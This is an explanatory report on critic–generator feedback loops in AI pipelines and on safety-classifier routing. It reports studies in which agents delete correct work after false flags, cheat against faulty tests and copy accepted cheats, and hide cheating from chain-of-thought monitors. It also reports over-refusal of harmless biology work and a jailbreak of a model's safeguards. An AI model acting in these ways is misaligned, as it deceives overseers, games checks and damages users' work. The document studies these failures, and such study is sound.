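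| Tongyi | 9.9% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 21.5% |
| DR Tulu | 11.4% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 16.3% |

Chen and colleagues report a headline range of 16–28%, which matches the last column, but individual results range from 8.5% to 38.6%. For a critic that flags specific missing content, the relevant figures are in the content column, which averages about 31%.

Because the formula counts only declines, random changes in the judge's verdicts would inflate its result. Two of the researchers checked 30 requirements that the judge had marked as broken and agreed with at least 95% of its verdicts on the drafts before and after revision, so most of the measured damage appears to be real.

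The break rate explains how an agent can follow nearly every instruction and still produce a worse report. If a critic flags k unmet requirements, the agent incorporates a share a of them, and it breaks a share b of the m requirements that the draft already met, then the change in the number of requirements met is roughly:

change ≈ ka − bm

Suppose a draft meets 12 requirements and the critic flags one more. With an incorporation rate of 92%, the revision gains 0.92 of a requirement on average, so it is a net improvement only if the break rate is below 7.7%. At a break rate of 30%, it loses up to 3.6 of the original 12, and less if some of those are still partially covered. In Chen and colleagues' results, every agent except DR Tulu covered less of the rubric after content feedback.

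Citations also got worse. On the 101 general research questions, the faithfulness score of OpenAI's reports fell by 10.3 points after content feedback and by 19.9 after format feedback, which should not have affected the citations. Across all the questions and types of feedback, OpenAI's revisions contained on average 7 fewer supported claims. Perplexity's agent did worst when told only to reflect, with 68% of its revised reports containing no citations. DR Tulu lost far less, and some of its scores rose slightly.

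More rounds of feedback did not solve the problem. On a subset of 75 questions, Chen and colleagues gave the agents content feedback until each had written four drafts, and compared them with an ideal agent that made every requested change and broke nothing. By the fourth draft, the gap ranged from 9% for OpenAI's agent to 26% for Perplexity's. The agents also undid earlier fixes. Perplexity's second drafts met 90% of the requirements flagged so far, but its fourth drafts met only 66%, although the earlier feedback was still in its context.

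*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that three newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of about 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. The models were doing ordinary editing tasks without a critic, so repeated editing alone can cause this damage.

### When the flagged work was correct

The effect of false flags is easy to see in software because tests can show whether a program worked before the revision. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* reports that critics invented flaws in working programs, and that the generator introduced real bugs while trying to fix them. Smaller critics made this worse. They were meant to save money, but caused so many extra rounds that the total cost rose.

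A critic that runs the program does much better than one that only writes feedback. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares two methods of revising the same initial programs, using seven models and three benchmarks. Self-Refine relies on the model's own written feedback, while Self-Debug adds results from executing the code. Self-Refine lowered the share of correct programs in 16 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 8.07 points. Self-Debug raised it in 16, by up to 9.57 points, and left it unchanged in the other five. Self-Debug rarely broke a program that already worked.

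Often the generator can't check whether a flag is right. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks around this problem in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each task, an agent has a correct piece of work, and then a message or file wrongly identifies it as the cause of a later problem. The agent can find the reasons for the original work, but it can't reach the system that holds the evidence needed to settle the matter. It should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

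In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent found no replacement certificate and recognised that removing the current one would disable secure connections. It removed the certificate anyway, and the connections failed. Of 14 recent models, MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, damaging correct work in 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept that the original was at fault and then make the harmful change, while stronger ones often made it after finding the evidence that supported the original.

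Mao and colleagues designed the accusations to be persuasive, and some appealed to authority or urgency, so these rates do not predict how often an ordinary critic's false flag will cause harm. False flags that are hard to check are still common in research pipelines. For example, when a critic flags a sound claim because its source is behind a paywall, the generator may not be able to open the source either. Agents also damaged work they had just finished more often than earlier work that came with saved evidence, and in a critic–generator loop, the generator has nearly always just finished the draft.

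### What a rising acceptance rate can prove

Some experiments report large gains from the loop. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *CAF-Gen*, used it to turn 402 annotated essays into formal maps of their arguments. A creator drew each map and a reviewer checked it, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles. The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the maps in the first round and 91.3% within the five-round limit.

This increase can't establish by itself that the maps got better, because each essay had up to five chances to pass. Suppose revision had no effect on quality and every new map had the same independent 34.6% chance of acceptance. The share accepted within five rounds would then be:

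1 − (1 − 0.346)^5 ≈ 88%

That is close to the reported 91.3%. Chance alone would probably produce a lower rate in practice, because some essays are harder than others and the models ran at a setting that reduces random variation. But the calculation shows how high an acceptance rate can climb without any improvement.

Baba and Chudziak's own checks provide better evidence. They compared the first and final maps for ten corrected essays and judged the final map clearly better every time. In one case, the reviewer flagged an argument that was labelled as an appeal to positive consequences but was really about negative ones, and the creator corrected the label. When they compared the accepted maps with the original annotations, they found that the maps kept 99.1% of the original links between statements, but only 67.1% of the links in the maps matched an original one. Some of the additions were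 sensible inferences, though one of ten essays examined had become cluttered with redundant arguments. Without the same scores for the first maps, this comparison can't show what the loop changed.

To find out whether a loop helps, an operator should have an outside judge score the first and last drafts of every task without knowing which is which, including tasks for which the critic never accepted a draft. A generator can learn to satisfy its critic in ways that make the output worse, and the acceptance rate would still rise.

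### Reducing the damage

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of keeping edits local. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan with an instruction to change nothing else. In the second, a separate model with a search tool made the revision in place of the research agent. For OpenAI's agent, the break rate under content feedback fell from 29.6% to 16.1% with the plan and to 10.7% with the separate reviser. For DR Tulu, it fell from 25.6% to 14.1% with the plan and to 9.5% with the separate reviser.

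Citations did not benefit in the same way. The faithfulness score of OpenAI's reports fell by 22.2 points with neither remedy, by 26.3 with the plan and by 30.4 with the separate reviser. With DR Tulu, the plan turned a small loss into a small gain, but the reviser made the loss larger. An operator who tracked only the break rate would have chosen the separate reviser for both agents and got less reliable citations.

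Both remedies still had a model regenerate the whole report. In a stricter design, the generator would return only a replacement for the flagged passage and a program would insert it, so the other passages could not change. Chen and colleagues did not test this design. It would require the critic to flag every passage that repeats an error. Otherwise, if the generator corrected a net loss in one paragraph, the old figure might remain in the summary.

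Sending flags together also helps. When Chen and colleagues included several unmet requirements in one message, the agents still incorporated most of them, and the break rate fell. This fits the formula above, since each rewrite puts the whole report at risk and a larger batch allows more repairs per rewrite.

A later draft can undo an earlier repair, which the critic would catch by rechecking earlier requirements. A critic that checks only the latest changes would miss a source or figure that has disappeared from another section. For research reports, the pipeline can keep a list of the claims and citations that have passed and ask the generator to account for any missing from the new draft.

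The pipeline should also save every draft, because the last is not always the best. In the *Feedback Friction* experiment, accuracy could never fall, because the researchers had an answer key and removed each question from the loop once the model answered it correctly. A software pipeline can use tests in a similar way, rejecting any revision that fails a test the previous version passed. For a report, a judge that can make mistakes has to score the drafts, and the highest-scoring draft will sometimes be the one it overrated most.

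These measures protect a sound claim from a false flag only if the generator is allowed to leave the claim unchanged. Mao and colleagues found that a simple rule about evidence reduced false admissions of fault, and that a gate in the surrounding software, triggered by warning signs during the run, cut the measured harm by 74%. In a research pipeline, the generator could answer a disputed flag by quoting the supporting passage or stating that it can't open the source, then pass the claim to another checker before anyone edits it.

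## When does passing the critic stop meaning that the output is good?

A pass is informative only if the critic passes good outputs much more often than bad ones, and a loop can reduce that difference. Each extra round gives a faulty draft another chance to pass. A generator that reads the critic's comments can also learn which features earn a pass, whether or not they help the reader. Researchers call it over-optimisation when an imperfect critic's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Reward hacking is the narrower term for getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Revision that doesn't exploit the critic can also damage a draft, but over-optimisation is harder to notice because the critic's score rises.

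### Why later passes are worth less

Suppose every draft a generator can produce for some task is wrong, and the critic independently passes 5% of wrong drafts. The chance that at least one of n drafts passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

If every draft is bad, the chance that the critic passes at least one is 5% for one try, 34% for eight and 64% for twenty. The loop stops as soon as one passes, so the customer receives the draft the critic misjudged.

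Most pipelines handle a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and the mixture changes from round to round as tasks pass and leave the loop. In an invented example with 100 tasks, the generator gets a draft right 60% of the time on half of them and 2% of the time on the other half. The critic passes 90% of right drafts and 5% of wrong ones. Rejected tasks get a new draft in the next round, and all these rates stay the same. In the first round about 31 drafts pass, and 11% of those are wrong. By the eighth round 70% of the drafts that pass are wrong, because nearly all the remaining tasks are ones the generator rarely gets right. An operator who checks a sample of approved drafts should therefore record the round in which each one passed.

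In a real loop, the tries aren't independent. If the generator resubmits the same wrong draft to a consistent critic, the second verdict adds no new chance of error. But a generator that follows the feedback changes what the critic objected to, so its next wrong draft may be more likely to pass. If the chance of a false acceptance rose by three points a round, from 5% to 26%, the chance of at least one over eight rounds would be 75%, compared with 34% if it stayed at 5%.

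The final charging brief may be an example of this. It passed the critic with a quotation that didn't contain EVgo's net loss, but one run isn't enough to show that the feedback led the writer to use it.

### The essay experiments of 2024

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a critic's scores with human scores as a feedback loop progressed. The loop started from 23 human-written college application essays from 2019 or earlier. The same model was both author and judge, first GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and added written advice. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three human annotators graded every version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

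With GPT-3.5, the judge scored the original essays about as the humans did, but it scored the rewritten ones much higher than they did. The human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the gap was smaller because the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. The scores diverged when the author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and more so when both saw three. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. Each setting had only 23 essays, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

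The paper attributes the inflated scores to using the same model in both roles. The author model and the judge fall for the same shortcuts, so the author model moves towards essays that the judge misjudges. One of the paper's own controls counts against this. When the same model scored each essay without the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited the model's blind spots, those scores should have been inflated too. Some of the inflation probably came from what the judge had in its prompt. A judge that can see its earlier advice might give credit for following it, whether or not the essay improved. That account is also incomplete, since a judge that saw three rounds while the author model saw one had plenty of history and no significant inflation.

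In any case, an operator can easily give the critic a fresh context each round as a precaution, as the charging brief's grader had, or have a second copy of the critic score the final draft without the history. The charging brief shows that a fresh context doesn't prevent every false acceptance.

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a 2024 paper by a separate group led by Alexander Pan, studied side effects. Pan and colleagues summarise an experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging to a simulated audience, and the tweets also became more toxic. The score didn't measure toxicity, whereas in the essay experiment the judge and humans used the same rubric and their scores still diverged. The model's weights didn't change in either experiment, which is why the reward hacking is called "in-context".

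### What newer critics let through

Critics newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also pass too many bad outputs. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, tested loops that edit TikZ code, which describes a drawing in text. An instruction might ask the generator to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark. The critic compares the pictures before and after the edit, and the loop stops only if the critic gives the top score. Eight people rated the results, and the table counts a drawing as right only if they judged the instruction perfectly applied.

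| Critic | Generator | Passed drawings that were right | Right drawings that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL 30B | 67% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Qwen3-VL 30B | 32% | 78% |

When Qwen judged its own drawings, about two-thirds of the ones it passed were wrong. Part of the difference from Gemini comes from the generators. Before any feedback, Gemini got about 75 of the 100 tasks right and Qwen got 20 to 24, so Qwen's critic had many more wrong drawings that it could pass by mistake.

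Gemini's scores agreed less with human ratings on its own drawings (rank correlation 0.46) than on those of Qwen, the weaker generator (0.71). This suggests that the better model's remaining mistakes are harder to see, which complicates the hopeful reading of the GPT-4 essays, that the problem shrinks as models improve.

Reux and colleagues used two artificial critics to separate the value of a critic's verdict from the value of its comments. The first gave no written feedback and scored each picture by its similarity to versions that people had already rated perfect. With this critic, Gemini got 85 drawings right. When Gemini judged the pictures itself, it gained about two. The second critic always replied that the instruction had not been applied. Qwen gained about as much from that fixed reply as from its own critiques, while Gemini got worse, because a critic that never passes anything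 keeps sending correct work back for changes. Reux and colleagues conclude that a weak generator mainly needs useful comments and a strong one needs an accurate decision about when to stop. The similarity critic isn't a practical remedy, since it needs correct answers in advance.

Generators can also adjust to a critic before receiving any feedback. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability, and on whether partial success earns points.

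### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a method that limits how often the loop ends with a wrong output, even when the critic makes mistakes and the generator adapts to it. The method assumes that the operator can pay for a more reliable check, such as an expert's review, on past runs but not on each new one.

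**Labelled runs.** The operator records complete runs of the loop and applies the costly check to every round's output, including outputs the critic rejected. With these labels, the operator can see what scores the critic gave to wrong outputs in each round. The operator then divides the runs into two sets, one for measuring evidence and one for calibration.

**An e-value for each round.** When a new run reaches round t, the method starts from the assumption that the current output is wrong and measures the evidence against it. An e-value is a number, never negative, that averages at most 1 when the assumption is true, so a large value is strong evidence that the output is right. Let w be the critic's latest scores in the new run. Let w_1 to w_N be the corresponding scores of the N past outputs that were wrong in the same round. L estimates how much more likely a pattern of scores is for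 a right output than for a wrong one. Then:

E_t = (N + 1) · L(w) / (L(w) + L(w_1) + … + L(w_N))

The formula works like a bet. A gambler divides one coin among N + 1 score patterns, trying to guess which is the new one, and receives N + 1 times the amount placed on the new one. If the new output is wrong, its pattern is the same kind as the others, so no strategy has an expected payout of more than one coin. Suppose there are 99 past wrong outputs whose L values average 1, and the new output has an L of 40. The e-value is 100 × 40 / 139, or about 29. A poor estimate of L makes the method slower to accept good outputs, but the e-value remains valid.

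**Online e-BH.** Testing every round creates many chances of error, so the method needs a rule for combining the e-values. Online e-BH adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of limiting false discoveries, to tests that arrive one at a time. The operator chooses an error limit α and divides it among the rounds in shares γ_t that add up to 1. The method accepts the output of round s if:

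E_s ≥ 1 / (α · γ_s · k)

Here k is the largest number for which at least k outputs so far clear the bar. With α at 10% and equal shares over 30 rounds, a single output needs an e-value of 300, while three outputs need only 100 each. The bar falls because one error is a smaller share of three acceptances than of one. The bar is still very high. An e-value can't exceed N + 1, so with 99 past wrong outputs, no output could pass on its own.

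**Calibration.** The second set of labelled runs determines how far the operator can safely lower the bar. The method applies the rule to these runs at several scales and picks the most permissive scale that keeps the average error within α, whatever the new run's error turns out to be. At a scale of 16, for instance, the bar would fall from 300 to about 19, and the e-value of 29 would pass. If no scale qualifies, the loop accepts nothing.

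The result is a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted outputs that are wrong:

E[ wrong outputs accepted / outputs accepted ] ≤ α

The limit holds however the generator adapts within a run, because it adapted the same way in the past runs. If wrong drafts usually look convincing by round 20, the labelled wrong drafts from round 20 of those runs do too, so a high score in that round is weaker evidence that a draft is good.

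For a loop that returns at most one output, the guarantee limits the chance that a run ends in a false acceptance to α, and a run that accepts nothing counts as zero error. If α is 10% but only a fifth of runs return an output, up to half of the returned outputs could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. An operator therefore also has to report how many runs return nothing.

Hegazy and colleagues first simulated a critic whose scores gradually stop matching the true values over 50 rounds. With a 10% limit, the average error was 8.2%. They then tested the method on protein design, building plausible structures around a fixed functional fragment. Either RFdiffusion or Proteina generated eight structures per round for 30 rounds. After the first round, four of the eight started from the previous winner. The critic generated eight amino-acid sequences for each structure, predicted their folds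 with a fast model (ESMFold), and scored how well they matched the structure. AlphaFold 3, a slower predictor, served as the check on the critic.

The test used 300 labelled runs for each generator and treated each run in turn as the new one, using 199 of the others for the e-values and 100 for calibration. Raising the limit from 5% to 20% increased both the errors and the number of designs returned. The error rate changed little whether one, five or ten designs were requested. AlphaFold 3's assessment is itself a prediction, so the test measures how well the rule predicts a better model's assessment, not whether the proteins would fold that way in a laboratory.

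The same approach could work for research reports, but with three rounds per report, labeling 300 past runs would take 900 careful reviews.

### When new runs differ from the logged ones

The guarantee requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the logged runs. The generator may do anything within a run, but one run must not affect the next, so a pipeline designed to carry feedback between runs breaks this condition.

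Suppose that 2% of wrong drafts in the log received the critic's top score, compared with 60% of right drafts. A top score is then 30 times as likely for a right draft, and any lower score is about 0.41 times as likely. With plenty of past data the e-value is close to this ratio, and for wrong drafts it averages 1, as it should:

0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 0.41 ≈ 1

Now the pipeline stores a note that the critic passes financial figures when the brief quotes an annual report. The generator starts quoting annual reports everywhere, including in drafts where the quotation doesn't contain the figure, and 10% of wrong drafts get the top score. The average becomes:

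0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 0.41 ≈ 3.4

The method now overstates the evidence for wrong drafts by a factor of 3.4. Without the calibration step, a guaranteed limit of 10% weakens to about 34%. With calibration, the old limit also fails, because the scale came from runs without the note. The new run's scores don't reveal the problem, because a real improvement would also produce high scores.

A changed threshold, a substituted model, a training update or a shift in what customers ask for can have the same effect. Memory also makes the log weaker evidence. If 300 runs share one growing store of notes, each run depends on those before it, so they are not 300 independent examples.

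An operator can restore the condition by freezing the loop state, so that the labelled runs and the new ones use the same version of the notes, weights and thresholds. The operator then has to collect fresh labels after each update. This is realistic for a store that changes once a quarter, but impractical for a model like Cursor's, which has a new version every five hours. Hegazy and colleagues suggest giving more weight to past runs that resemble the new ones, but combining this with their calibration method is an open problem.

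### Training against the critic

Over-optimisation can also happen during training. When a critic's verdict is part of the reward, a generator may learn to do better work, or it may learn only to avoid the faults that the critic can detect.

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study of OpenAI models, tested a critic that reads another model's written reasoning. GPT-4o could catch the stronger o3-mini cheating on coding tasks, and was far more effective with access to the reasoning than with only the actions and outputs. Adding such a critic to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when optimisation was light. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent, according to the summary in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

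Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) later described a similar pattern, using a small training run outside any production model to estimate the effect of applying training pressure directly to a model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the features of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

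If those solution features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while disclosed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. So suspicious words in the reasoning declined much faster than disclosed shortcuts did. An operator who monitored the reasoning by counting those words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

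In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning was why the generator stopped mentioning cheating in the other run, although the evidence comes from comparing small runs. A critic whose judgments don't affect the reward can still catch shortcuts in the reasoning, because the generator hasn't been trained to hide them from it. Another possible response is to train the critic alongside the generator, which has its own risks.

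### Accepted cheating as an example to others

A false acceptance can also spread if other generators see it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so the automatic critic flagged it and passed only code written to fool the critic. The instructions forbade such code. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report the faulty test.

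When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence that only the teams had received, which said their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, the critic in this setup. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

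From the second round on, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, labelled accepted or rejected. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One example was usually enough:

| Agents that cheated | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
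| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in every setting, since Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Vaid's rates also come from problems where code could pass only by cheating, so they don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

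An accepted cheat could influence other agents by showing that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed what the record said about it. When Vaid added a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The cheat's recorded status therefore affected copying, but most agents still copied the method even with the note.

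A better critic solved only part of the problem. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved just 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. The reviewer's flags were correct, but every agent still saw a working cheat in the record. A pipeline with several generators could keep rejected work out of the shared history and pass on only the reason for the rejection.

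Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was 12%.

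Warnings were much less effective once the critic had approved a cheat. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did when the record marked it as accepted.

Cheating carried over to new problems mainly through the conversation context. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, where no cheat had carried an "accepted" label, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

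## How do flags change which model or process handles a request?

Routing is the choice of which model, tool or person handles a request next. A flagged draft usually goes back to the generator that wrote it, but the system can also send the work elsewhere, and the new route can remain in effect after the flagged input is gone.

### When escalation is worth the cost

Escalating a flagged item means sending it to a process that costs more than letting it through. The cost may be a person's time, a larger model's fee or, in a fallback, the quality lost by using a weaker model. A router should escalate when:

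chance of a fault given the flag × loss that escalation avoids > cost of escalating

Escalating a faulty input avoids, on average, only part of the damage the fault would do, because the next process can also miss it. Suppose an unsupported claim in a research report costs the operator $20 in corrections and refunds. A human checker costs $6 per claim and catches nine faults in ten, so escalating a faulty claim avoids an average loss of $18 (0.9 × $20). Escalation saves money if more than a third of the flags are right ($6 / $18).

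The two invented classes of claims from the earlier example fall on opposite sides of that line. The critic correctly flags 64 claims in each class but wrongly flags more in the second.

| | 10% false-flag rate | 25% false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flags sent to the checker | 156 | 294 |
| Share of flags that are right | 41% | 22% |
| Cost of checking | $936 | $1,764 |
| Loss avoided | $1,152 | $1,152 |
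| Net result | $216 gained | $612 lost |

An operator who measures the share of correct flags in the first class and applies it to both will send every flag to the checker and lose $612 on the second class. Across both classes, 128 of 450 flags (28%) are correct, which is below the threshold, so an operator who used this average would escalate nothing and give up the $216 gain on the first class. The operator needs a separate estimate for each class and has to update it as the generator improves.

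### Letting the type of error select the repair

The loss avoided also depends on where the router sends the work. This matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program retrieves documents and a model answers from them, because either step can fail. If the search returned the wrong documents, a stronger generator won't help much.

*RAG-Critic* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier systems that put a critic inside this process. Self-RAG (2024) evaluated its own work as it ran, so it could adjust both the retrieval and the answer. Corrective RAG (2024) evaluated and refined the retrieved content. In both systems, the critic's evaluation could change the retrieved evidence as well as the answer's wording.

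RAG-Critic, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2025, chooses a repair based on the type of error. Dong and colleagues collected wrong answers from 15 open models on nine datasets and sorted the errors into seven broad types, such as irrelevant information in the retrieved documents or an incomplete response. They divided these into 19 narrower types and more than 4,000 specific ones. They then trained a small model to judge whether an answer is wrong and to label its errors.

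If the critic passes an answer, the system keeps it. Otherwise, a planning model receives the question, the documents, the answer, the error labels and a table that matches error types to remedies. It writes a short program from five functions, which retrieve documents, rewrite the question, split it into smaller questions, refine a document or generate an answer. For a question about short-wave broadcasting, the errors the critic flagged included irrelevant and incomplete information. The planning model's program clarified the question, summarised each document and generated a new answer.

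With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, RAG-Critic raised the average F1 score over seven datasets to 34.0, from 28.7 for ordinary RAG, which has no critic. Self-RAG scored 24.7 and Self-Refine 22.2, both worse than ordinary RAG. However, Self-RAG did best on a set of questions that need long answers. Three other generators gained between 2.8 and 3.8 points from RAG-Critic. All of these models date from 2024.

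Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure their contribution. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the score fell by 5.7 points without the planning model and by 4.2 without the trained critic. On two sets of simpler questions, removing the critic lowered scores more. So for harder questions, choosing the right repair was at least as important as having a good critic.

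The critic was much better at finding errors than at classifying them. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it recognised 95.8% of the right ones and 96.6% of the wrong ones. Its F1 score for identifying the type of error was only 65.2 on the seven broad types and 42.4 on the narrower ones. The test used the same list of error types as the critic's training, which probably favoured it over the other models tested. A correct flag with the wrong label can send an answer to the wrong repair. The research pipeline needs to fetch a source again if it didn't load, run a new search if the cited page is off-topic, and reword a claim if it goes further than its source. A router that treats all three problems as "insufficient" will often choose a repair that can't work.

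### Fallback on Anthropic's Fable models

AI companies also route requests based on flags, but the critics in their best-documented systems judge how dangerous a request is, not how well a claim is supported. Those critics' error rates therefore can't be used to estimate a citation checker's. The part relevant to other pipelines is how a flag outlasts the input that caused it.

Classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to detect potential misuse, check every request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged request about offensive cybersecurity may go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and one about biology, chemistry or the development of advanced language models may go to Claude Opus 5. Flagged requests that try to extract the model's reasoning are not passed to another model.

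In Anthropic's apps, the Opus model answers the flagged request, and the app notifies the user of the switch. Opus also answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If they do, the original message can trigger the same safeguard again because it is still part of the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the message before retrying.

The classifiers check everything else the model reads too, including files, search results and memory. In a research pipeline built on Fable, one retrieved paper about a virus could move the whole report to another model, even if the customer typed nothing about viruses. A note in memory could cause the same switch in a later conversation on a different subject.

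LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, reports that Fable 5.1 refused harmless biology tasks as well as dangerous ones, sometimes well into the work. In 40% of refusals partway through an analysis, the model had opened a file in a format used for single-cell data. This fits the idea that the data triggered the refusals, although runs that finished may have opened such files too.

Developers who use Fable through the API have to turn fallback on. After a conversation falls back, the API records which model answered and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* calls "sticky routing". The record holds a fingerprint of the conversation so far and the model's name, but not the messages themselves.

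Sticky routing avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably decline again, but it also keeps harmless follow-ups, such as a request to format the bibliography, from reaching Fable. The response to such a follow-up names the model that wrote it but lacks the marker that accompanied the switch, because no model declined the new request. A developer who counts only those markers will underestimate how many requests Fable didn't handle.

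### Account-level checks at OpenAI

At OpenAI, flags can affect a whole account. If automated systems identify many of an account's cybersecurity or biology requests as potentially risky, extra checks may temporarily run on every request it makes to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests on unrelated subjects. These checks can delay or withhold a response. OpenAI's help page describes plans to share this status between its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT, so that activity in one could affect requests in the other.

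The extra checks stop when recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and the temporary period ends, but new potentially risky requests can extend the period. If each new flag kept the checks on for another week, they would never stop for a security engineer who made 50 requests a day and was flagged once every five days. All 250 requests in those five days would get the extra checks, though only one was flagged.

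The user may be able to retry a delayed request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use these extra checks. A weaker model can therefore end up handling an unrelated request because the user didn't want to wait. Reporting a mistaken check on one response doesn't immediately stop the account-level checks. OpenAI states that a notice about the checks does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

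One user's flagged requests can also affect other users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the API and newer models such as GPT-6 Cyber, describes a threshold of suspicious activity above which OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to a model. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can limit the suspension to one user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access.

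OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the older GPT-5.3-Codex, describes a system that rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. It says that the system might flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that OpenAI planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. The help page for GPT-5.6 nevertheless describes account-level checks. Unlike request-level checks, these can detect a harmful task that someone has split into requests that each look harmless, because they cover the pattern across requests.

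A mark on a customer's account in the research pipeline would work similarly, since that customer's next report would get stricter checks even if all its sources were sound.

### The case for cautious flags

Fallback benefits users mainly by giving them an answer. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic argued that a response from Opus 4.8 was far better than a refusal. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. At first, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

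The routing rule shows why a developer might accept many false flags. Suppose a fallback costs the user $2 in lost quality but avoids a $10 million loss if the request is malicious. Fallback is worthwhile if more than one in five million flagged requests is malicious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though Anthropic knows they are probably harmless.

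This argument depends on how much loss the fallback avoids. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model until July 1. When Anthropic tested the technique, it found that Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. This suggests that sending such a request to Opus 4.8 avoids almost no loss, so even a small drawback for the user would outweigh the benefit.

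Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and warned that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic argues that the margin also limits jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass the safeguards. With a wide margin, a minor jailbreak may unlock only borderline requests and leave the dangerous ones blocked. The benefit of blocking a harmless request is then much harder to estimate, because it comes from protecting against other requests.

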